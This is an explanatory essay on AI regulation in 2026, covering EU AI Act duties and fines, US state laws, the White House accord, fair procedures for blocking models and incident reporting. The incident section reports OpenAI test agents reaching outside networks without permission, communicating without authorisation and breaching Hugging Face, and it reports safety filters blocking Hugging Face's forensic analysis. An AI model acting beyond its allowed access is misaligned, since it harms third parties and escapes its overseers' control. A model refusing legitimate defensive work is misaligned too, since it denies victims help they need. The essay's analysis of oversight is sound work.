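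None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which came into force on 27 July, postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in Annex III, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A hiring tool on sale before 2 December 2027 comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, which gives vendors a reason to sell tools before that date and avoid significant changes afterwards. Discrimination and data protection law cover the tool in the meantime.

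Many governments weren't ready either. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission their single contact point for supervision. By March 2026 only eight had done so, according to 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules, so an applicant's protection may depend heavily on where the employer is.

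### A systemic-risk model under EU law

The developer of the invented model, which was trained with 7.2 × 10²⁵ operations, has different duties, and they already apply. Like every developer of a general-purpose model, it must document the model, give information to firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Because the model is presumed to pose systemic risk, the developer must also test it (including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave), assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer doesn't need the Commission's permission to release the model.

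The Act does not define what counts as enough testing, so thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers must demonstrate compliance either by following the code, which is voluntary, or by some other means. By January 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had signed, xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta had declined.

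Under the safety chapter, the developer first writes down how much risk it will accept, in terms of measurable capabilities. It then examines at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, it works out how the harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It may release the model only if every risk is acceptable by the criteria it set, and it sends a report with its reasons to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

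Fixing the criteria in advance stops a developer from lowering its standards the week of a launch, but the developer still chooses the criteria. Outside evaluators must normally take part, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer has to publish summaries only in limited circumstances, so the public sees little of this.

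The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model and order changes (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). The AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. But Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. A team of that size can examine a few models closely and will depend on developers' own reports for the rest.

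### The maximum fines

| Breach of the AI Act | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| Banned practice | €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover |
| High-risk or transparency duty | €15 million or 3% |
| Misleading information to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% |
| Duty of a general-purpose model's developer | €15 million or 3% |

The higher figure normally applies. Under the 3 per cent rule, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million, so a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €30 billion could owe up to €900 million. In the first three rows, the lower figure applies to small and medium-sized firms, so a hiring-tool vendor of that size with a turnover of €40 million could owe at most €1.2 million for breaking a high-risk duty.

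The maximum fine depends on which rule was broken and the firm's size, not on how many people were hurt. A vendor whose tool unfairly rejects 20,000 people faces the same maximum as an equally large vendor whose tool unfairly rejects 20, although officials must consider the gravity of the breach when they set the actual fine.

### State laws and the White House accord

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act. California and New York rely mainly on disclosure, backed by penalties. California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any significant change within 30 days. Before releasing a new frontier model, the developer must publish a report that includes a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely copies these duties and creates an office in the state's Department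 of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's preferred term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control: safeguards that monitor a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks the safeguards, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives all their reports. The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies agreed to several.

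| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 2027 | Voluntary |
| Who is covered | Developers above the state's thresholds | The same | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX (owner of xAI) |
| Safety plan | Published framework | Published framework | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
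| External auditor | Not required | Not required | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Board review | Not required | Not required | A first meeting planned by 31 January 2027 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None |

On paper, the accord reaches a higher level than either state law because it includes outside testing. But it sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, receive a damning report a year later and carry on without breaking any rule.

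Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies were already taking, or had promised to take, some of the steps. It also quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who thinks only strong liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. The accord leaves room for Congress to turn its steps into law later. It may be most useful as a trial, since legislators will learn, before they make audits compulsory, whether auditors can get the access they need.

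The state penalties are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of revenue for the smallest firm in California's upper tier, compared with the EU's 3 per cent. A developer would probably worry more about the publicity than the fine.

### If-then commitments

Both the state laws and the EU's code build on the idea of if-then commitments. In October 2023, in *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues asked developers to make such commitments while governments were still writing rules. Each commitment pairs a dangerous ability with a response. For example, a developer might promise that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, it will not release the model until filters and security reach a stated standard. People who disagree about when such a model will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does. If it never arrives,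 the promise requires little beyond the testing.

Anthropic had adopted a policy of this kind a month earlier, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy any model they could not keep below those thresholds. The method has worked at least once. In May 2025 Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for weapons.

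OpenAI and Anthropic have since weakened their harder promises. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew its commitment that, whatever its competitors did, it would stop training more capable models if its own safeguards were inadequate. A developer that pauses alone loses customers and may not make the world safer if a less careful one takes the lead. This is a serious argument, but the companies made their promises for exactly the situation in which it applies.

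The parts of if-then commitments that have become law are mostly procedural. California can penalise a large developer that doesn't follow the framework it has published, but the developer may replace that framework with a weaker one. The EU's code requires measurable criteria but lets the developer choose the level. For these commitments to hold under competition, legislators would have to set a minimum response that binds every developer at the same time.

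### The enforcement pyramid

A regulator also has to decide what to do first when a firm breaks a rule. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite gave the best-known answer in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They drew a pyramid with persuasion at the base, then a warning letter, a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the licence, and permanent loss of the licence at the top. The regulator starts at the base, moves up when the firm resists and moves back down when it cooperates.

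Most firms will fix a problem if someone explains it, and punishing them at once is expensive and makes them defensive. But persuasion works better when the firm knows what sanctions will follow if it doesn't act. Ayres and Braithwaite also pointed out that a regulator whose only sanction is closure is in a weak position because it will rarely dare to close a firm, so it needs intermediate sanctions to make its threats believable.

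The EU has started with the mildest level of enforcement. A Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office wants a "constructive dialogue" with developers (*Brussels gains new AI Act enforcement powers as autonomous AI tests regulators*). The levels above that are formal questions, testing, orders to change the model, fines and, at the top, removal from the market.

If hospitals, banks and ministries all run on one developer's model, closing the firm would hurt them before it hurt the shareholders. Because the firm knows this, the threat of closure at the top of the pyramid won't deter it, and the steps below lose force as well. The regulator needs sanctions that hurt the developer without cutting off its customers. It could stop the firm from taking new customers, disable one dangerous function, install an outside monitor at the firm's expense, or delay the next model while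 the current one keeps running. Delaying the next model is probably the strongest of these, since a frontier developer's value depends so much on what it releases next.

The other difficulty is that a developer may replace a model before the regulator rules on it. Suppose the regulator takes four weeks to get answers, eight to test the model, and twelve to hear the developer and decide. A developer that releases a model every ten weeks will have two newer ones on sale by the time the decision arrives in week 24. The order should therefore cover successor models with the same fault. Otherwise, the developer can comply by retiring a model it was about to replace anyway.

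When a risk is severe and irreversible, the regulator should skip the lower levels of the enforcement pyramid and have the power to act immediately. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black argued in *Really Responsive Regulation* (2008) that escalating sanctions step by step may be unsuitable where the risk is catastrophic. A developer that has lost control of a dangerous model, for example, should not get a warning letter first. The pyramid is a good default for late paperwork and weak bias tests, where a second chance does little harm.

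### Kaminski's objections

All of this assumes that control according to risk is the right approach. Kaminski thinks lawmakers adopt it without noticing the problems that come with it. Regulators who use it typically assume that people will use the technology despite its harms, so they focus on repairing the product and lose sight of whether it should be used at all. The approach also favours harms that officials can count over those that are difficult to count, such as humiliation or the loss of a fair chance. The people whose injuries are left out are often those who already have the least power. Regulators may also present a political choice as a technical finding.

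Another set of invented figures illustrates her concern about individuals. Suppose human recruiters wrongly reject 20,000 applicants a year, 1,000 of them disabled. A hiring tool cuts the total to 15,000, but 3,000 of those are disabled. A regulator who looks only at the total will count 5,000 fewer errors and approve the tool. But if the number of disabled applicants hasn't changed, a disabled applicant is now three times as likely to be wrongly rejected, and risk regulation often gives that person no claim against anyone.

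Defenders of risk regulation reply that the AI Act bans some uses outright and lists fundamental rights among the things it protects, so neither the assumption of use nor the preference for numbers is absolute. They add that regulators can require error rates for each group, which would expose the problem in the example. Refusing the tool would also harm people, because human recruiters would wrongly reject 5,000 of them. Risk regulation can also be combined with individual rights, and Kaminski herself notes that the EU's data protection law does this.

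The reply about group error rates is sound but incomplete, because somebody still has to decide how much worse a disabled applicant's chances may become in exchange for fewer errors overall, and no test can settle that. The objection about individual claims mostly stands. Anyone may complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach in the Office's field, but a complaint doesn't entitle them to compensation.

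### Private governance with opt-in oversight

Other critics think the state is the wrong body to run a tiered system of duties and sanctions. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball proposes that private organisations set safety standards and certify developers, while government authorises and oversees the certifiers. Developers could choose whether to join, and those that did would get protection from liability when customers misuse their models.

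The case for private certification rests mainly on knowledge and speed. Private certifiers can pay market salaries, revise a standard in weeks and compete to find better tests, whereas a legislature may take years to change a definition. The fact that the EU has only 36 evaluators strengthens the argument. Government would keep the smaller job of checking the certifiers and removing the authorisation of careless ones, which it may be able to do well.

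But a certifier that developers pay and can replace has a reason to be lenient, as the credit rating agencies were before the 2008 financial crisis. Government could reduce the temptation by assigning certifiers to developers at random. Opt-in membership also leaves out the developers who most need watching, unless the reward for joining is large. The reward Ball proposes is large, but it takes away claims that injured people might otherwise have had, which makes Kaminski's last objection more serious.

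The White House accord lets companies choose their own private auditors and creates no agency to authorise or remove them. Adding that public supervision would be a modest change. Developers who join could receive a modest reward, such as fewer routine inspections once they are certified, while injured people would keep their right to sue.

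## Restricting or blocking a model by a fair procedure

Blocking a model takes it away from customers at once, often before anyone has proved that it is dangerous, whereas most regulatory duties leave a product on sale while the firm and the regulator argue. In June 2026 the US government used export law to force two of Anthropic's models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, off the market. Politicians and developers have argued since about what procedure the government should have followed.

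### The steps of a fair restriction

| Step | What it requires | In an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | A law that lets this official block this kind of product | Cannot wait |
| Trigger | A danger defined in advance, and evidence that the model poses it | Cannot wait, though weaker evidence may do |
| Notice | The firm learns what it must stop doing, and why | Must come with the order |
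| Access to the evidence | The firm sees the test results and reports against it | Can follow within days |
| Hearing | The firm answers before someone who did not accuse it | Can follow within days or weeks |
| Reasoned decision | The decider confirms, narrows or lifts the block and answers the firm's main points | Can follow the hearing |
| Time limit | The block ends on a stated date unless someone justifies it again | Must be in the order |
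| Independent review | A court can suspend or cancel the block | The court must be open from the first day, but its full judgment can come later |

The official needs legal authority before taking any other step, because a later hearing cannot grant a power that the law did not give. The first order has to include the time limit, because otherwise the official has little reason to hurry with the remaining steps.

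American courts have long allowed officials to act first in an emergency. In 1908 the Supreme Court upheld a Chicago ordinance that let health inspectors seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, because the owner could sue afterwards if they were wrong. The Court also requires the later hearing to come quickly. In 1979 it ruled on New York's fifteen-day suspension of John Barchi, a harness-racing trainer, after a drug test on his horse. The state could suspend him before a hearing because the laboratory result gave some assurance that the suspicion was sound. But it had violated due process because its law did not guarantee a prompt hearing afterwards, so he could have served the whole suspension before anyone heard his side.

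A developer is in much the same position as Barchi if it will have replaced the model by the time of the hearing.

Emergency orders also cannot recall copies of a model once its developer has published the files for anyone to download, so a block on such a model has to come before release. If the developer instead runs the model on its own computers, it can switch the model off and on again.

### The June 2026 order and the withdrawal of two models

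On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on the security of advanced AI. According to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026), he had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he worried that a similar policy could weaken America's lead in technology.

The order told officials to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks, and to decide what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model". Officials also had to design a voluntary framework, which Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes. A developer could ask whether its model was covered, give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and work with the government to choose those partners. The order stated that it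 created no mandatory licence. An article in Just Security argues that it could not lawfully have created one without statutory authority.

Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, a notice to a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic needed a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to be sure of complying.

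The government lifted the controls in two stages. First, Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and to its own foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. Then, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes his explanation, which relied on a new evaluation of "diversion risks", the danger that a product reaches someone who should not have it. The models returned on 1 July.

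Meanwhile, OpenAI changed its plans at the government's request and released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. The administration approved a broad launch about twelve days later, as the Center for American Progress recounts in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In early August officials finished the voluntary framework but did not publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, which models the framework covers, who may read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

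### The security reasons and the critics' case

In a letter that Reuters obtained, Lutnick justified the export controls by saying that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models, according to Kim (2026) in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*. Anthropic itself had announced in April that Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking.

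There is a reasonable case for acting fast on that concern. A foreign officer with an account can use a model to look for flaws in American networks without obtaining a copy of it, so controlling only the files would leave the easiest route open. Holding a hearing first would have given that officer more days of access. A detailed public explanation might also have shown other governments which abilities to look for. Even the Center for American Progress, which is very critical of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

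One objection concerns legal authority. Export law has traditionally covered transfers of sensitive technology, but Lutnick extended it to the mere use of a model. Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this extension unprecedented. The decision also had few checks. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed it and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts such decisions from the statute firms usually use to challenge federal agencies in court. A firm can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or exceeds the department's powers, but those claims are harder to win.

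Other critics doubt the government's motive. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the action arbitrary licensing after the fact and suggests that it continued the administration's feud with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. The known facts don't settle this. The model returned within three weeks, as one would expect if Anthropic had fixed a real problem, but also if the government had only wanted to show its power. Published reasons and a hearing would have helped outsiders tell which was true.

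The objection about informal pressure is the most serious for due process. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the June order really set up involuntary approval of new models, and cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. OpenAI received a request it could in theory have refused, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks earlier. A request has no legal trigger or time limit, and the firm has no order to appeal. The Center for American Progress imagines a government that secretly gives the Republican National Committee early access to a new model and refuses it to the Democrats. A simple remedy would be to require officials to put any request to delay a release in writing, with reasons and an end date, and to let the developer challenge it in court as if it were an order.

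Free speech may require even stronger protection. The Cato Institute objects that the government effectively forced the models to shut down without public explanation. American courts are very reluctant to let officials stop speech before it reaches the public. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court said that a film censor may hold a film only briefly, must go to court itself and must carry the burden of proof. Courts have not settled whether a model's output is protected speech, but a blocking law that met these conditions would be much safer from challenge.

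### Three designs for a blocking power

In response to the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). Two American proposals and the EU's existing law show different ways such a process could work.

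| | Senate negotiators' draft | Anthropic's draft | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who orders the block | The government | A federal court, at the Commerce Department's request | The European Commission |
| What justifies it | A judgement that the model is unsafe | A foreseeable, imminent risk of a listed catastrophe | A restriction that is "necessary and appropriate" |
| Who has to go to court | The developer | The government | The developer |
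| The model during the dispute | Probably off the market | On the market until the court rules | Off the market once the decision applies, unless a court suspends it |
| Status | Not law; negotiators had published no text by mid-September 2026 | A discussion draft that Anthropic says it will revise | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 |

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report on a bill under negotiation in the Senate, in talks led by John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophes. The government could block certain unsafe models, and the developer could challenge that decision in federal court. At the time of the report, the negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government should have or who should run the safety tests.

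Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, is much more protective of developers. The risk must be of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and it must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control. Independent evaluators who find an imminent risk of this kind must report it within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The Commerce Department must then make its own detailed case to a federal judge, who decides every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators.

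The draft drew immediate criticism. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports an objection from Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode that the draft requires the judge to consider the harm a block would do to the developer, its users and the public, but does not mention the harm that leaving the model on sale could do. The draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Hashim argues that this could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now.

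Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse, but that the standard should not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He promised to revise the language on state law and compared the proposal with the way courts handle urgent dangers at work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answers that ordinary workplace risks are a poor comparison for mistakes that nobody can undo. He also points out that under the workplace statute a judge can order a stop without notice to the employer, for at most five days. Mowshowitz would take a suspect model down first and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court.

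Article 93 of the EU's AI Act already lets the European Commission require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market. The Commission can order a developer to reduce a systemic risk only if a test has raised "serious and substantiated concern". Withdrawal is a harsher step, but the Act requires only that it be necessary and appropriate. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and can make any promises the developer offers legally binding.

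The developer's procedural rights come from an older EU regulation on product safety. The Commission must give the exact grounds for its decision and explain how to challenge it. The developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the measure takes effect. In an urgent case the Commission can act first, but it must then hear the developer as soon as possible and review the measure promptly. The developer can ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision, but the block stays in force during the case unless the court suspends it.

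The EU's design comes closest to the steps of a fair restriction because it treats a prior hearing as normal and provides for emergencies. Its main gap is the lack of a fixed time limit on emergency measures. The Senate draft lets the government act quickly but makes the developer start the lawsuit. Anthropic's draft protects the developer but leaves a possibly dangerous model running while lawyers prepare the case. A compromise could let the government block a model for two weeks on its own authority, then require a judge's approval for any extension. The developer would lose a little time at most, and the government would have to produce its evidence early.

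### How likely a disaster must be to justify a delay

Suppose, with invented figures, that a 30-day delay costs $300 million and could avert a loss of $100 billion. The delay is worth its cost if

chance of the loss × $100 billion > $300 million

so the chance has to exceed 0.3 per cent, or 3 in 1,000. The size of the loss matters a great deal. If the danger were a loss of $1 billion, which is where Anthropic's draft begins, the same delay would pay only if the chance exceeded 30 per cent.

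A longer restriction costs more and therefore needs stronger evidence. If a permanent ban on the same model would cost $20 billion:

| Restriction | Cost (invented) | Chance of a $100 billion loss above which it pays |
|---|---|---|
| Block for 30 days | $300 million | 0.3% |
| Block for 180 days | $1.8 billion | 1.8% |
| Permanent ban | $20 billion | 20% |

If testers think there is a 2 per cent chance of disaster, a one-month block is easy to justify, unlike a ban. The testers can use the month to find out more, and if the block turns out to be a mistake, it lasts only a month.

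The calculation assumes that the delay prevents the loss. Waiting makes a model safer only if someone uses the time to find and repair the fault. If a month of work would succeed only half the time, the chance of disaster has to exceed 0.6 per cent to justify the delay.

A low threshold also means that most blocks will turn out to be unnecessary. Out of 1,000 models that each have a 0.3 per cent chance of causing the disaster, about 997 would not have caused it. A short block is therefore a precaution and should not count as a finding that the developer did something wrong. There is a fair argument for compensating developers for part of the cost, since the public benefits, but officials with a limited budget might then hesitate to block a model when they should.

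Judges would need clear instructions about what the government has to prove. They should ask whether the evidence reliably shows that the chance of disaster is above the threshold. A judge who instead asked whether disaster was more likely than not would refuse to block the model at a 49 per cent chance, accepting an expected loss of $49 billion to save $300 million. Nobody can precisely measure a chance as small as the threshold, so the statute should list triggers that a tester can observe. One might be that the model broke into a well-defended practice network without human help.

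### Secret evidence and repeated renewals

Weak evidence is enough for a short block only because a hearing will soon test it. If the evidence is classified and the developer cannot see it, the hearing may not correct a mistaken block. The June order makes this problem likely, since both the tests and the level at which a model becomes covered are classified, so a developer could fail a test without having seen it or knowing the standard.

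Courts have found partial solutions in other security cases. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit reviewed a presidential order that forced Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects near a naval site in Oregon. It held that Ralls was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence, but that the government could keep the classified evidence secret. Some courts go further and require an unclassified summary of the classified evidence, or let a lawyer with security clearance read that evidence on a company's behalf.

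These methods should work better for AI than for spying or terrorism, where the evidence often comes from an informer whose life depends on secrecy. Much of the evidence against a model comes from testing it, and the developer can repeat a test if officials explain the task. The developer may find that the tester used an old version or turned off a safeguard, or that officials made a simple mistake, as they did in Anthropic's supply chain case. Where officials cannot disclose a test, a judge should review the full results with help from an independent technical expert, and the block should be shorter because the developer can do less to challenge it.

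Repeated renewals can also turn a block into a ban, even when the evidence justified only a month's delay. Each extra month seems to cost only another $300 million, so an official who considers one month at a time may think a 0.3 per cent chance is enough every time. But if the developer replaces its models every ten weeks, a 30-day block renewed twice will outlast the model's commercial life.

The same evidence should also count for less at each renewal. If a month of competent testing has found nothing, the danger is probably smaller than it first seemed. Meanwhile, waiting may do the developer more harm, because customers sign contracts with competitors and don't come back. In the supply chain case, Anthropic told the court that business partners were already rethinking their contracts, and the judge granted it a preliminary injunction, as Axios reported.

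A statute could prevent this by requiring more evidence for each extension. The government might block a model for 14 days on its own authority, for another 30 with a judge's approval and new test results, and for longer only after a full hearing at which it proves the case for a ban. The same limits should cover later versions of the model, or officials could start a new 14-day block with every update. Days when a developer refuses to give testers access should not count toward the limits, because the developer could otherwise get its model back by waiting.

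## Reporting and investigating an incident

Officials can't restrict a dangerous model or help the people it has hurt until someone tells them about the incident. The developer usually finds out early but often has reasons to keep quiet.

In the main case so far, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents (AI systems that carry out a series of actions without approval of each step) when they gained unauthorised access to outside systems. The main victim was Hugging Face, whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI had seen warning signs since May.

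### The steps after an incident

1. Detect: someone notices the problem and knows whom to tell.
2. Stop: someone with the authority to do so pauses the system.
3. Preserve records: staff copy the logs before they repair anything.
4. Notify: victims hear in time to protect themselves, and authorities in time to warn others.
5. Investigate: people who did not make the original decisions find the causes.
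6. Publish: other developers and the public learn what happened.
7. Correct: the developer fixes the causes, and everyone fixes mistakes in their earlier accounts.

Repairing a system can destroy evidence needed to investigate an incident. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt a server that its agents had compromised, and the rebuild cleared the messages the agents had left there. Investigators might have lost some of their best evidence if the company hadn't saved the old storage first.

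Reporting quickly also makes it harder to be accurate. Hugging Face's first notice, on 16 July, reported access to limited internal data while the company was still assessing the effects on customers. The company published a fuller reconstruction on 27 July and then corrected its account of how long the attack lasted and what role third parties played. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, thinks the first notice had the right level of certainty. Reporting rules should encourage such notices by accepting an incomplete first report and requiring updates, as the EU's rules do.

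### From the first warning to publication

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | An OpenAI team sees agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After another alert, OpenAI finds a serious compromise of an internal server and repairs it |
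| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 10–13 July | Agents breach Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was responsible |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents, and it tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down the last running version it has found of the model family mainly responsible |
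| 26 August | OpenAI and outside reviewers publish reports |

OpenAI detected trouble three times before the breach, but the information did not reach everyone who needed it. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders who handled the July alert did not know that, in May, another team had seen unauthorised communication between agents. They treated the compromised server as a security incident and closed the routes they had found, but the tests resumed before the company understood the wider containment failure.

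Hugging Face had to investigate without knowing whose agents had attacked it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the company reported the breach to law enforcement and hired outside forensic specialists, and it advises users to replace their access tokens. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's team wanted to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the models' safety filters blocked the work, so the team switched to an openly available model. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its models without those filters. Developers should arrange such access for defenders in advance, since victims need it within hours.

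In its first public account, OpenAI did not say what data its agents had reached or how long they had had access. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked the company to release the details for others to study and to provide $100 million worth of computing for cyber defences. On 24 July OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date, according to Fortune (2026). It published the report 36 days after its first disclosure, which isn't slow for a complex investigation, but it had no obligation to publish one.

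### Reporting duties in the EU, California and New York

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline | Recipient | In force? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73, on high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights law, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 15 days, but 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | National authority where the incident happened | In practice from December 2027 |
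| AI Act, Article 55, on models with systemic risk | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay"; the EU's voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, but 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | Since January 2026 |
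| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services | From January 2027 |

Article 73 has no practical effect yet because it depends on the postponed rules for high-risk systems. Of the four, only Article 55 and SB 53 applied in July 2026, and neither clearly covered the breach.

California's definition of a critical safety incident has four parts. The first covers tampering with or theft of a model, and the second covers loss of control over one, but both require death or bodily injury. The third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The breach caused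 no physical injuries and far less than $1 billion in known damage. Scott Wiener, the law's author, called this gap a mistake.

The EU's definition is broader, and its voluntary code, which OpenAI has signed, specifically includes serious cybersecurity breaches, with a five-day deadline for reporting them. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duties in Article 55 apply once a developer places a model on the market. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the damage. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played a smaller part and has since gone on sale, so the duties may have covered its part. It makes little sense for the law to depend on this distinction, because Hugging Face suffered the same loss whether or not the model was on the market.

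### When the clock should start

Suppose, hypothetically, that a law had clearly covered the breach. OpenAI's deadline would have depended on which event started the clock.

| Start of the clock | 72 hours | 5 days | 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, first sighting | 29 May | 31 May | 10 June |
| 27 June, alert | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 20 July, confirmation | 23 July | 25 July | 4 August |

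Starting the clock on 27 June instead of 20 July brings every deadline forward by 23 days, while cutting the reporting period from 15 days to 72 hours brings the deadline forward by only 12. If the clock starts at confirmation, even the strictest deadline falls ten days after the breach ended, and OpenAI's public disclosure on 21 July would have met all three deadlines. A legislator who wants earlier warnings should therefore first make the clock start earlier. The length of the period then matters too, because a 72-hour limit would have required a report by 30 June, a week before the tests resumed, while a 15-day limit would have allowed it to arrive on 12 July, in the middle of the breach.

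Under SB 53, the reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, but people can disagree about when a suspicion becomes a discovery. A better trigger would be an event that staff can recognise at once, such as a system under test reaching a network it isn't permitted to access. With that trigger, the reporting period would have started on 26 May.

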